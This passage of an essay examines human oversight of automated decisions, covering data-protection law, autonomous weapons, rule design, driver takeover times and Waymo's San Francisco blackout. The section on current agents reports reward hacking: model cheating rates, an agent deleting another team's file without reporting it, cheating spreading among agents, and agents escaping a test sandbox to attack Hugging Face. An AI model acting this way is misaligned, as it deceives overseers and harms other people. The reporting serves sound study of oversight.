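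The text of Article 22 may still change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed making automated decisions easier, partly by clarifying that a company can use the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision. In March 2026 EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed a draft by member states that appeared to remove the proposed changes to Article 22 (*Assessment of the first draft*, 2026). The member states agreed their joint position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations with the European Parliament come next (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Until those end, companies have to follow the existing article and the SCHUFA ruling.

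### What counts as real involvement in the UK and California

Britain inherited Article 22 from the EU and has replaced it. Under section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since 5 February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Such decisions are now generally lawful, but restrictions remain on those that use sensitive data, such as health records, or rely on one particular legal ground for using personal data.

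A company that makes a significant decision this way must tell the person about it and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes the change as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*.

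The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but it requires people to consider how far the decision relies on profiling. Ministers can specify by regulation which cases count. The ICO's draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), proposes criteria.

Regulations from California's privacy agency that took effect in January 2026 apply to technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, which means that the business uses the technology's output without human involvement. They cover significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and health care. Businesses that already automate such decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

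| | UK regulator's draft guidance | California's regulations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the reviewer must understand | The system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks | How to interpret the output and use it in the decision |
| What the reviewer must consider | The data and factors behind the decision | The output and any other relevant information |
| What the reviewer must be able to do | Change the decision before it takes effect | Make or change the decision on the basis of their own analysis |
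| What follows if there is no such reviewer | Information, a chance to comment, human intervention and a right to contest | Notice, access to an explanation and, with exceptions, a right to opt out |

The loan clerk who sees only a score and an approval button would fail both tests, because she has the authority to say no but not the information to judge when she should.

Under the UK draft, the reviewer must meet the criteria for every decision. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions have had no human involvement. Designing the system doesn't count as involvement either. In one of the ICO's examples, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and the human involvement is meaningful because an HR manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning. If an algorithm sets a factory worker's pay for each shift and nobody reviews the rate,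 the decision is solely automated.

A British lender can still use a lighter form of review that techno-optimists prefer, such as checking only a sample of decisions, if it gives the safeguards to applicants whose decisions it doesn't check. This is close to the arrangement suggested earlier, in which a lender offers a hearing to applicants who ask for one. Similarly, a business in California need not let people opt out of an automated decision if it lets them appeal to a person with the authority to overturn it.

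Both definitions also give companies a reason to present token review as real, because real human involvement exempts them from the special duties on automated decisions, including the UK duty to let people contest the outcome. If regulators accept a token reviewer, the applicant loses those protections without getting a real review. The definition therefore needs to be strict. An early draft of California's rules was stricter than the final version. It also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, which could have included scores that people usually follow. The agency dropped that wording after businesses objected.

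Britain has a weaker test for its intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human being "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence them. A clerk who pressed a button to approve every decision without reviewing it would meet this test, because she could have rejected it.

The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports inconsistent implementation of meaningful human involvement. In recruitment, the ICO concluded that employers need more safeguards than its evidence suggests they have, as quoted in Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. Employers don't yet have final guidance, which the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed as forthcoming on 13 November. The ICO plans to use the guidance in a statutory code of practice, according to its *Automated decision-making, including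 profiling* (2026).

### Weapons: "appropriate levels of human judgment"

The AI Act does not cover military systems. The best-known national rule on autonomous weapons is the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023. It requires designers to make sure that the people who command and operate a weapon can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force.

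The directive doesn't specify how much judgment is appropriate. US officials have explained that the amount depends on the weapon, the mission and the setting, and that exercising judgment need not involve manual control of the weapon. A commander could do so by deciding where, when and against what to launch it. This is close to Wood's view that people can control a weapon even if they can't call it back.

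Some of the directive's other requirements are more concrete. Weapons must go through realistic testing, and operators need training and controls they can readily understand. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area that its commander and operators intended. If it can't, it must stop or request further input. Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though the department can waive this review for an urgent military need. The directive is internal policy, so the department can rewrite it without Congress, and it doesn't bind other countries.

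An international standard is some way off. In November 2026, after more than a decade of UN talks in Geneva without a treaty, governments agreed to begin drafting rules. They have not decided whether these will be legally binding, and the United States and Russia have resisted binding rules.

In the meantime, the existing laws of war require attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate harm, whatever weapon they use. But these laws do not explicitly require a person to approve an attack or be able to call it off, and campaigners want the new text to include that requirement.

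### Can a duty to oversee make things worse?

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, thinks that many of these laws rest on a mistake. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies. Some restricted solely automated decisions, some insisted that officials keep their discretion, and some required human input to be meaningful. Green makes two main criticisms:

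1. People mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. They struggle to judge how good an algorithm's advice is, and they often override it in the wrong cases.
2. The policies therefore legitimise flawed systems. An agency can answer doubts about an algorithm by pointing to the official who makes the final decision. If something goes wrong, that official may become a moral crumple zone.

The second criticism is more original. If Green is right, a useless reviewer can be worse than none even if they change no decisions, because without one the agency might have had to fix the algorithm or give it up.

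Green would require an agency to show, before adopting an algorithm, that using one is appropriate for the decision at all, and to provide evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review both justifications, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

In *The Ironies of Automation Law*, Meg Leta Jones (2015) studied five attempts to protect a human value by putting a person into an automated process or taking one out, including Europe's earlier right to fair decision-making. Jones found that such attempts tend to backfire because lawmakers focus on what the machine can do and neglect how people and machines depend on each other.

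Green's first criticism is too broad if it means that reviewers never help. The judge in Dane County did better than the bail algorithm, at least under some ways of weighing errors. That finding doesn't count against Green's proposal, which asks agencies to produce this kind of evidence. Results also vary widely between experiments, which is another reason to ask for evidence about the particular task.

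The harder problem is that the burden of proof falls only on the new process. An agency that decides benefit claims slowly and badly by hand could continue without justifying anything, while a better automated process waited for evidence and a public vote. A fairer rule would compare the new process with the existing one and let an agency run a limited trial to collect the evidence. Green was writing about governments, and private lenders and employers have no obvious public body to approve their systems, so a regulator would have to do it.

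### Do the duties cost more than they prevent?

Critics of regulation object that oversight duties impose definite costs to prevent harms that may never occur. A company has to train staff, document their work and redesign its software even if its system rarely makes mistakes. A small firm may decide not to offer a useful product at all. If reviewers introduce more errors than they correct, the company's decisions get worse despite the expense.

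The best-known savings figure comes from the EU, which presented its simplification package as a way to save businesses €5 billion by 2029, according to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026). That total also covers changes to cookie rules, data sharing and privacy law, so we can't use it to work out what human oversight costs. It also leaves out the harm that the existing rules prevent.

Some critics are more worried about how authorities interpret the rules. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), from a blog of the International Center for Law & Economics, complains that privacy regulators have turned the GDPR into a "law of everything" and would read new exemptions narrowly too. The SCHUFA case lends this some support, although the broad reading there came from a court. The credit agency had reasonably believed that its customers made the decisions,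 but the court ruled in 2023 that the agency's scores could be decisions too. A narrower reading of "decision", however, would have let a company avoid Article 22 by splitting one decision between two firms, to the applicant's detriment.

The objection is strongest against rules that push companies to put a person into every decision, and weaker against Article 14, which requires measures in proportion to the risk and lets a company oversee the system as a whole. A critic would need to know how much deployers spend on Article 14 and how many harmful errors their overseers stop to show that it costs more than the harm it prevents. Neither critics nor defenders have those numbers, because deployers don't have to comply until December 2027 at the earliest.

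## Which decisions to fix in rules and which to leave to people

Whatever the law requires, a company still has to choose how much to decide in advance, by building limits into a system, and how much to leave to the people who oversee it. Lawmakers face a similar choice, which lawyers describe as one between rules and standards.

A rule fixes the answer before the case arises, such as "do not drive faster than 50 km/h". A standard states an aim and leaves someone to work out what it requires in each case, such as "drive at a reasonable speed for the conditions". The rule is easy to follow and enforce, but 50 km/h is too fast in thick fog and needlessly slow on an empty, straight road. The standard can handle both conditions, but drivers can't be sure what a court will call reasonable. A good rule takes more work to write than a standard but less to apply, so rules are worth writing when the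 same situation comes up thousands of times.

A machine rule is stricter than most legal rules because nobody interprets it when it is applied. A police officer can overlook a car going slightly over the speed limit, but software can't unless someone has programmed in a tolerance.

### What machine rules do well and where they fail

Machine rules are consistent, so two loan applicants with the same figures get the same answer whenever they apply. Rules are also fast enough to stop a card payment before it goes through. And people can examine a written rule before it affects anyone. Claimants' groups could argue about the $800 limit in the benefits example, but they could hardly argue in advance about a tired caseworker's decisions. This last advantage disappears if the agency keeps the rule secret, or if the software learned a scoring formula that nobody can read.

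Rules fail in cases that their writers did not foresee, such as the claimant who earned all her money in the first half of the year. They can also conflict. Suppose a self-driving car must never cross a solid line and must always leave 1.5 metres when passing a cyclist. On a narrow road, it will get stuck behind the first cyclist it meets. Its designers could rank the rules, but any fixed ranking will sometimes be wrong, because crossing the line is harmless on an empty straight road but dangerous on a blind bend.

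A system can follow a rule literally while defeating its purpose. The obvious remedy is to give it a standard instead. Applying a standard used to require a person, but a language model can now read an applicant's letter and judge whether her explanation is reasonable. Techno-optimists can fairly argue that the old division, with rules for machines and standards for people, is out of date. Whether they are right depends partly on how reliably current models act on the purpose of their instructions.

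### How far instructions bind current agents

Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent satisfies a task's checks while violating its intent, the definition that Efroni (2026) uses in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports these results:

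| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

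The exact figures are uncertain because each scenario ran about five times per model. The 0.8% may represent a single run, and the range for Claude Opus 5.5 extends from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between the best and worst models is far too large to be chance, so a company that gives the same instructions to two different agents may get very different behaviour.

These rates don't directly measure disobedience, because an agent can undermine a task without breaking an explicit ban. Tests by Britain's AI Security Institute come closer, counting an action as cheating if it is a shortcut outside the task's scope or one the rules explicitly forbid. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of 475 runs and Claude 4.7 Opus in 9.1%. When researchers asked afterwards, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half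 the time. Some may have misunderstood what the rules allowed, which is a reason to write clearer rules. But MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) notes that agents sometimes break such instructions even while mentioning them in their reasoning.

An instruction that works on one agent may fail in a group. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. When told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of the agents cheated in the first round. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too.

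For any important limit, the designer should remove the agent's ability to break it. The agent in the storage scenario could not have deleted the other team's file if its account had lacked permission. Even such barriers need testing. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### Could a robot follow the laws of war better than a soldier?

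Ronald Arkin argues in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* that robots could eventually treat civilians better than frightened or angry soldiers do. A robot has no life to protect, so it can hold fire when the situation is unclear. It need not feel fear or a desire for revenge. It could also have better sensors, combine information faster than a person, and report violations by the soldiers around it.

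Arkin cites a US Army survey of troops in Iraq, published in 2006, in which about 10% of soldiers and marines reported mistreating noncombatants, by hitting or kicking them or by damaging property unnecessarily. Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to do so. In the same survey, only 55% of soldiers and 40% of marines said they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant.

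One of Arkin's examples is less convincing. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. Arkin attributes this partly to "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe. But according to Jones, nobody in the crew was willing to challenge the ship's radar system, which was designed to detect Soviet bombers and had initially identified the airliner as an enemy. Both accounts may be true, but a robot without fear could still have acted on the wrong identification.

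To put the idea into practice, Arkin's laboratory designed an "ethical governor" and built a prototype in simulation. The name comes from the device that James Watt used to keep steam engines within safe limits. The governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that would carry it out:

1. It turns data from sensors and other sources into statements such as "the target is near a medical facility". The robot may not fire unless it is certain enough of what the target is, and people set that threshold before the mission.
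2. It checks every active prohibition. One of them forbids attacking a target close to a cultural landmark. A single violation blocks the attack.
3. It checks whether the mission's orders require an attack. If they don't, the robot holds fire.
4. It compares weapons and firing positions that would neutralise the target and picks the one expected to cause the least carnage. If that is still too much for the target's military importance, it tries a less effective weapon. If no weapon is acceptable, the robot holds fire.

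Critics object that the laws of war require judgment at the points where the governor needs a ready answer. The principle of distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians. A man with a rifle may be a fighter or a farmer guarding his animals, and the governor can apply every rule correctly and still kill the farmer if the sensors mislabel him. Proportionality is a legal standard that forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage, but it doesn't say how many civilian deaths would be excessive when the target is, for example, a bridge. The governor's last step needs something like that number, so somebody has to choose it before knowing the circumstances of the attack.

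Arkin replies that robots don't have to be perfect, only better than soldiers, to save civilian lives. He lists target discrimination among the "daunting problems" that remain, and says it is too early to tell whether the project will succeed. In his 2009 book, he starts his detailed design by supposing that the other necessary technologies exist, according to the synopsis in Just Security's *Ronald C. Arkin*.

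This reply is good for distinction, because researchers could compare how often robots and soldiers misidentify people under the same conditions. It is weaker for proportionality, because there is often no agreed answer to score them against. A governor could still usefully block attacks that almost everyone considers unlawful, such as one on a working hospital. That would be a much stronger reason to add a governor to a commander's decision than to remove the commander.

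### When the system's own record is not enough

The governor's dependence on its sensors is one case of a general problem. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses "internal record" for all the inputs, states, outputs and logs that a system can read. Suppose two runs leave identical records, but the system kept to its goal in only one of them. A monitor that reads only the record must give the same verdict on both, so it will be wrong about one. Adding more monitors that read the same record doesn't help.

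A reference in a scientific paper can have plausible authors, a title, a journal and a year, and still point to an article that doesn't exist. Early in 2026, about one in 277 biomedical papers cited such an article. Even a careful reader has to search the literature to detect this.

Li and colleagues use "anchor" to mean a point where outside information or human authority enters a system. But software can search the literature too, so needing outside information does not always mean needing a person. A person who only rereads the record is no better off than the software. To add anything, a loan officer has to be able to ask the applicant about facts that are not in the file.

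Their argument for human judgment is mainly about authority. Machines can do the routine checking, but people or institutions must be able to set and revise the goals. This follows almost directly from assuming that the system exists to serve human purposes, which few techno-optimists would deny. The argument doesn't settle how many individual decisions people need to make.

### What is lost when a rule cannot be broken

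Even a rule that works perfectly may have a drawback. Lucy (2024), in *Legal Regulation, Technological Management and the Future of Human Agency*, compares two ways to stop speeding. Lawmakers can publish a speed limit and enforce it with penalties, in which case drivers have to know the limit and choose whether to obey. Or engineers can build cars that cannot exceed the limit, which makes the driver's knowledge and choice irrelevant. Lucy calls this second approach "technological management", a term from the legal scholar Roger Brownsword.

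Lucy argues that a wholesale move from law to technological management would reduce human agency, by which he means people's capacity to understand the world, deliberate about it and have some control over how they act in it. He thinks we can measure agency, at least in principle, by counting the kinds of action open to a person. Suppose I can walk down a street, take a neighbour's orange juice and walk away, but an electronic fence keeps you out of the neighbour's house. I have three actions available and you have two.

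Lucy accepts that losing the chance to steal juice or break the speed limit matters only if agency can be valuable even when people use it badly, and he offers little defence of that view. He also doubts that people freed from routine choices will make more fulfilling ones, because the companies behind the technology have so far shown little respect for their users' agency.

The speed-limited car is a poor example of the danger. It removes one kind of action and leaves the driver free to choose the destination, the route and any lower speed. It also saves pedestrians whom speeding drivers would have killed, preserving their future actions. Lucy treats fewer deaths as a benefit but doesn't count those actions. If he did, he might well find that the car increases human agency overall.

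The argument is stronger in unusual cases. A driver with a badly bleeding passenger may have good reason to speed. Under an ordinary speed limit, she can break the law and explain herself afterwards, but she can't do that in a car that prevents speeding. An emergency override that records its use would solve most of this problem. The objection is much weaker for a robotaxi, which has no driver whose choice the limit takes away. Lucy's concern is more serious for systems that settle people's rights, such as an automatic land register with no way to question an entry.

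### A procedure for sorting decisions

Li and colleagues grade tasks by how easily someone can verify the output, how long and irreversible the chain of actions is, how contested the goals are, and how much accountability the outcome demands. For sorting individual decisions, five questions are more convenient:

1. **Can someone undo the action before it does serious harm?** If so, the system can usually act first and people can correct mistakes later. The answer should cover the whole sequence of steps. If each step has a 95% chance of being right, given that the earlier ones were, the chance that 13 steps are all right is 0.95¹³, or about 51%. A check therefore belongs just before the step that nobody can undo.
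2. **How bad could the result be, and for whom?** If it could be very bad and no plausible case would justify the action, forbid it and block it technically.
3. **Can the designers list the facts that matter, and can the system observe them?** If so, a rule may work. If not, somebody must be able to obtain the missing facts. Jones recommends an inventory of what is predictable and unpredictable about an automated system.
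4. **Would informed people still disagree if they had all the facts?** If the same disagreement comes up in every case, someone with authority should settle it once and publish the answer. If it depends on the details, a person should decide each case.
5. **Is there time for a person to think?** If not, asking for approval adds little. The designers should choose a safe default, such as braking or holding a payment, and have someone review it afterwards.

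The answers can conflict. A possible collision puts lives at risk, which may be a reason to leave the decision to a person, but a person may not have time to act. The system then has to act, and its designers need strong evidence beforehand that it acts well. The answers also depend on judgment, so the company should write down its reasons and let others challenge them.

### The procedure applied to loans

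Suppose a lender uses software to handle personal loans of up to $10,000. It might sort the decisions like this:

| Decision | Treatment | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use an applicant's religion or ethnicity in the score | Forbidden; the scoring software never receives the data | Serious harm that no case would justify |
| Make up a missing income figure | Forbidden; the software must request the figure | It could saddle someone with a debt they can't afford |
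| Ask for a missing payslip | Automatic | A mistake is easy to correct |
| Approve a loan if all debt repayments together take up at most 35% of verified income | Automatic | The facts are predictable and the possible loss is limited |
| Respond to signs of identity theft just before a payout | Automatic hold, then a person decides | There is little time, and a hold is easy to lift |
| Decide on an applicant above the 35% limit | A person decides | The circumstances vary, and a refusal may do serious harm |

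One applicant earns $3,000 a month, already repays $700 and would pay $250 on the new loan. Her repayments would take up 31.7% of her income, so the software approves the loan. A second applicant earns $2,400 a month, already repays $650 and wants the same loan. His repayments would take up 37.5% of his income, so the case goes to a loan officer. The applicant explains that one of his debts, which costs him $150 a month, ends next week. The officer confirms this with the other lender, recalculates the figure as 31.25% and approves the loan.

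Scoring software can comply with the ban on using ethnicity and still defeat the ban's purpose, because an applicant's postcode may reveal much the same information. To find out whether this is affecting decisions, the lender has to compare approval rates between ethnic groups, using data that it keeps away from the software.

Wrongful refusals are harder to find because, as with the bail decisions, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. The lender could lend modest amounts to a small random sample of applicants just above the limit and see how many repay.

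The lender must also decide who may change the rules. A loan officer can make an exception to the 35% limit for one applicant but can't change the limit itself. A credit committee can change it, within the law, after testing the new limit on past applications and recording its reasons. Two senior people from different departments should have to approve removing a prohibition, much as changing the laws of war stored in Arkin's governor requires two keys. Nobody at the lender may remove a prohibition that the law imposes. The software should not have permission to edit any of these rules. If officers keep making the same exception, for instance for debts that are about to end, the committee should consider making it a rule.

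## When people step in and how many are needed

A person can step in before an action, during it or afterwards, and the timing determines how quickly they must work and which harms they can prevent. The lender's loan officer can spend an afternoon on one applicant because no money moves until she decides, but few overseers have that much time.

| | Approval beforehand | Interruption | Review and reversal |
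| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time it needs | The action must be able to wait for an answer | The harm must develop more slowly than a person can notice and stop it | Someone must find the error before the damage becomes permanent |
| Harm it can prevent | Any harm the person can foresee from the request, even if irreversible | Harm that builds up, such as a long series of deletions | Lasting damage from reversible errors, and repeats of any error |
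| Main cost | Every action waits, including the correct ones | Someone must keep watching, and the stop command must work | The first victims bear the harm, and someone must keep good records |

Making an action reversible is often the easiest way to give a person more time to step in. Suppose an agent is about to delete 600 old files. If its owner takes five seconds to approve each deletion, she spends 50 minutes on the job. If the agent deletes ten files a second without approval, and she needs 20 seconds to notice a mistake and stop the agent, she loses 200 files. But if deleted files stay in a bin for 30 days, she can check them next week and restore any she needs.

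Interrupting an autonomous system also depends on somebody responding. In May 2026 a Waymo carrying Elliot Slade and his fiancée drove through traffic cones into a closed highway lane and sped up. According to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026), Slade pressed the support button, but nobody answered until the car had left the highway by itself.

Later review can still protect other passengers. In November, California banned Waymo's cars from freeways, and the company paused freeway driving across the country (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

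### How long a person takes

A driver who takes over from an automated car has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide what to do, and then brake or steer. The car also needs time to respond. Taking over prevents a crash only if there is enough time for all of this.

Researchers usually measure "takeover time" from the car's request for help to the driver's first deliberate braking or steering. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review by Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), lists average takeover times for 520 cases from earlier research. They ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72. At 120 km/h, a car travels about 91 metres in 2.72 seconds.

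The average takeover time in 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers was only 1.14 seconds. Manufacturers' test drivers are usually trained to watch the road, so ordinary drivers may well be slower. A designer can't rely on the average for either group, because a minority of drivers take much longer than the rest.

Takeover time should also include the seconds after a driver first touches the brake. In the studies that Liang and colleagues compared, drivers took 2.65 seconds on average to respond, but the recommended warning times allowed six more seconds for them to handle the situation. The recommendations ranged from 5 to 15 seconds. Experiments often use seven seconds, though some researchers found that drivers given that long still had a poor grasp of what was happening around them. With a much longer warning, a driver who sees no danger may mistake the request to take over for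 a false alarm.

Drivers of many cars on sale today are expected to notice trouble without being asked to take over. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, examined 6,206 takeovers on real roads. In about two-thirds of those that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the system switched off.

They also looked at 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. They measured the time left before a collision if neither vehicle changed speed. In 78.5% of the cases, that time fell lower in the five seconds after the handover than in the five seconds before it. When drivers braked, it reached its lowest point an average of about 1.2 seconds after the handover.

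This shows that danger can keep growing after a person takes control, so a person is a poor main safeguard against sudden hazards. The drivers may not have made things worse, since braking takes time to work and nobody knows what the system would have done if they had left it on.

Remote helpers also have to deal with network delay. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its American staff and 250 for those abroad. Both are short compared with human reaction times. A car can wait far longer if all the staff are busy.

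### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and put traffic lights out across the city. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go, a precaution Waymo had introduced when its fleet was smaller. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog. Cars stopped in the street while they waited for answers.

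Waymo reported 829 cars in the outage area and 1,593 stops of more than two minutes, or nearly two per car, according to the filing *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). In 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, put the number of stalled robotaxis at over 1,500, but it seems to have counted stops as cars.

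The other 4% is about 64 stops, which fits the county's count of at least 63 manual retrievals. Waymo told KQED (*Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, 2026) that its own crews or tow trucks retrieved cars 62 times and that first responders had to move two more. City records show that first responders moved robotaxis in at least four incidents.

The filing from SFMTA shows how the delays affected emergency crews:

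| Time | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 2:20 p.m. | The first fire crew reaches the substation and finds a Waymo blocking traffic, which firefighters have to move |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out, and a stalled Waymo blocks its way |
| 5:28 p.m. | City staff first call Waymo's emergency hotline about the ambulance |
| 5:32 p.m. | Firefighters set out for another fire, and the city tells robotaxi companies to avoid the area |
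| 5:43 p.m. | Dispatchers call the hotline because a Waymo is blocking another crew on its way to that fire |
| 5:53 p.m. | A dispatcher is still on hold |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service, and city staff call again about the ambulance |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives more reports of robotaxi problems than at any other time that day |

The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Dispatchers called the hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. So emergency workers trying to get the cars moved were in one queue while the cars waited for advice in another.

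The city counted 42 incidents involving robotaxis between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six the Saturday before. It thinks the true number was higher, because its staff were too busy to record everything. It also says it's hard to separate the harm the robotaxis did from the effects of the blackout, which would have caused traffic jams anyway. According to Fortune (2025), Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, said the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the episode an "operational management failure".

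### How many staff a fleet needs

At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, Waymo's representatives declined to give the ratio of remote staff to cars, according to SFCTA. Yet two weeks earlier, the company had said publicly that about 70 staff were on duty worldwide at any time for its fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43. These staff answer requests from the cars and do not watch them continuously.

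The more important missing number is how often the cars ask for help. Seven companies, including Waymo and Tesla, refused to disclose it for *Remote Back Seat Operators*, an investigation that Senator Edward J. Markey's office published in March 2026. Without that number, outsiders can't tell whether 70 people are enough.

Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars, each car asks for help once an hour, and each answer takes 30 seconds. On average, about 8 staff are busy at any moment (1,000 requests per hour × 30 seconds ÷ 3,600). If a blackout raises the rate to 20 requests per car per hour and answers still take 30 seconds, that average rises to about 167.

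| Invented fleet of 1,000 cars | Normal hour | Blackout |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requests per hour | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Staff needed just to keep up | 8.3 | 167 |
| Requests that 12 staff can answer | 1,440 | 1,440 |

Requests don't arrive evenly, so the company needs a few more than 8.3 people even in a normal hour. Call centres estimate how many people they need with a formula called Erlang C. With nine staff, about three-quarters of the cars would have to wait, for 45 seconds on average. With twelve, fewer than a fifth would wait, for about eight seconds. Twelve seems sensible for a normal hour, but in the blackout twelve people can answer only 7% of the requests.

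In practice, a car that is already waiting wouldn't keep sending new requests, so fewer than 20,000 would arrive. But once the queue had built up, a typical car would drive for three minutes and then wait for about 39, so only about 70 of the 1,000 cars would be moving at any moment.

The Erlang formula assumes that cars run into trouble independently of each other. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (Goodall, 2024) shows how an emergency that stops many cars together could overwhelm remote operators. If all American driving were automated, and each car needed five minutes of help once every 397 hours, about 19,000 remote operators working in shifts could serve the whole country. Boston alone has about 147,000 cars on the road at an average moment. If an emergency stopped them all, the entire national workforce couldn't help them all at once.

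Remote help may still be a good idea. In *Beyond Safety Drivers*, Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019) modelled support centres that receive many tasks at once and found them much more efficient than putting a safety driver in every car. However, the tasks in their model come in batches because several people help one car at the same time, which is less demanding than a city full of cars that all need help.

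A staff shortage may not fully explain what happened in San Francisco either. Even if each of the 7,000 crossings had needed a 30-second answer, the total would have been about 58 hours of work, or less than an hour each for 70 people. But Waymo may have had fewer than 70 people on duty that night, the answers may have taken longer, or the requests may have come in bursts.

Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, suggests another possible cause in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. Robotaxi companies may be bad at deciding which requests to answer first. Smith noticed that some of the robotaxis were blocking others. Answering requests in order of arrival could waste time on a car that can't move until the one in front gets its answer.

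### More staff or fewer questions

One response is to hire more people. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to make sure companies have backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. Waymo says it has improved its ability to add staff during major incidents, but could not tell the hearing how many it had hired.

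In the invented example, being fully prepared would require about 155 extra people ready for a blackout that might come once a year. They could do other work in the meantime but would have to be available within minutes. If the blackout also brought down the mobile network, the cars couldn't contact them.

The other response is to make the cars request help less often and give them something safe to do when nobody answers. Twelve staff could keep up if each car requested help 1.4 times an hour instead of 20. Many requests in a blackout involve the same question, so one person could answer it by sending the whole fleet information on which districts have lost power. Waymo's main fix is similar, in that it now gives its cars information about power cuts so they can cross dark junctions "more decisively".

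Some of the discarded checks may have been preventing crashes. Their value is uncertain because, as Waymo told its regulator, the company couldn't always determine whether a car had needed help without an expert review of each stop. Remote staff also make mistakes. In one case examined by federal investigators, a Waymo illegally passed a school bus after a remote worker gave it incorrect information. Before removing a check, a company should measure how often it catches errors and how often it wrongly overrides the system, as it would for any other reviewer.

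A car also needs a safe state it can reach without a human reply. Several companies told Markey's office that their cars are often designed to pull over if they can't reach remote staff in time. Smith argues that merely pausing in a live traffic lane, where a human driver wouldn't, should not count as reaching a safe state. In heavy traffic, though, there may be nowhere to pull over, so a fleet has to start leaving the streets before they fill up. Waymo suspended its service more than three and a half hours after the fire crew met the first blocked road.

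Techno-optimists can fairly argue that a robotaxi that stops when it is unsure is safer than a driver who guesses, and Waymo's low crash rate supports them. But hundreds of cars stopping at once create a danger that mostly doesn't show up in crash statistics. Designing cars to request help less often and to fall back to a safer state when they can't continue would probably reduce this danger more than adding staff, because those changes still work when the whole fleet has the same problem.

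Neither remedy helps when a car fails to detect that it's in trouble. Koopman told The New York Times, in an article that The Star reprinted, that this happens often. The car then sends no request for help, so police, passengers or firefighters have to raise the alarm, and the company still needs people to answer them. Since 1 July 2026, California has required a hotline that connects first responders to a person within 30 seconds. Other new state rules require companies to direct their cars to leave an emergency zone within two minutes of an official message, according to The Robot Report.

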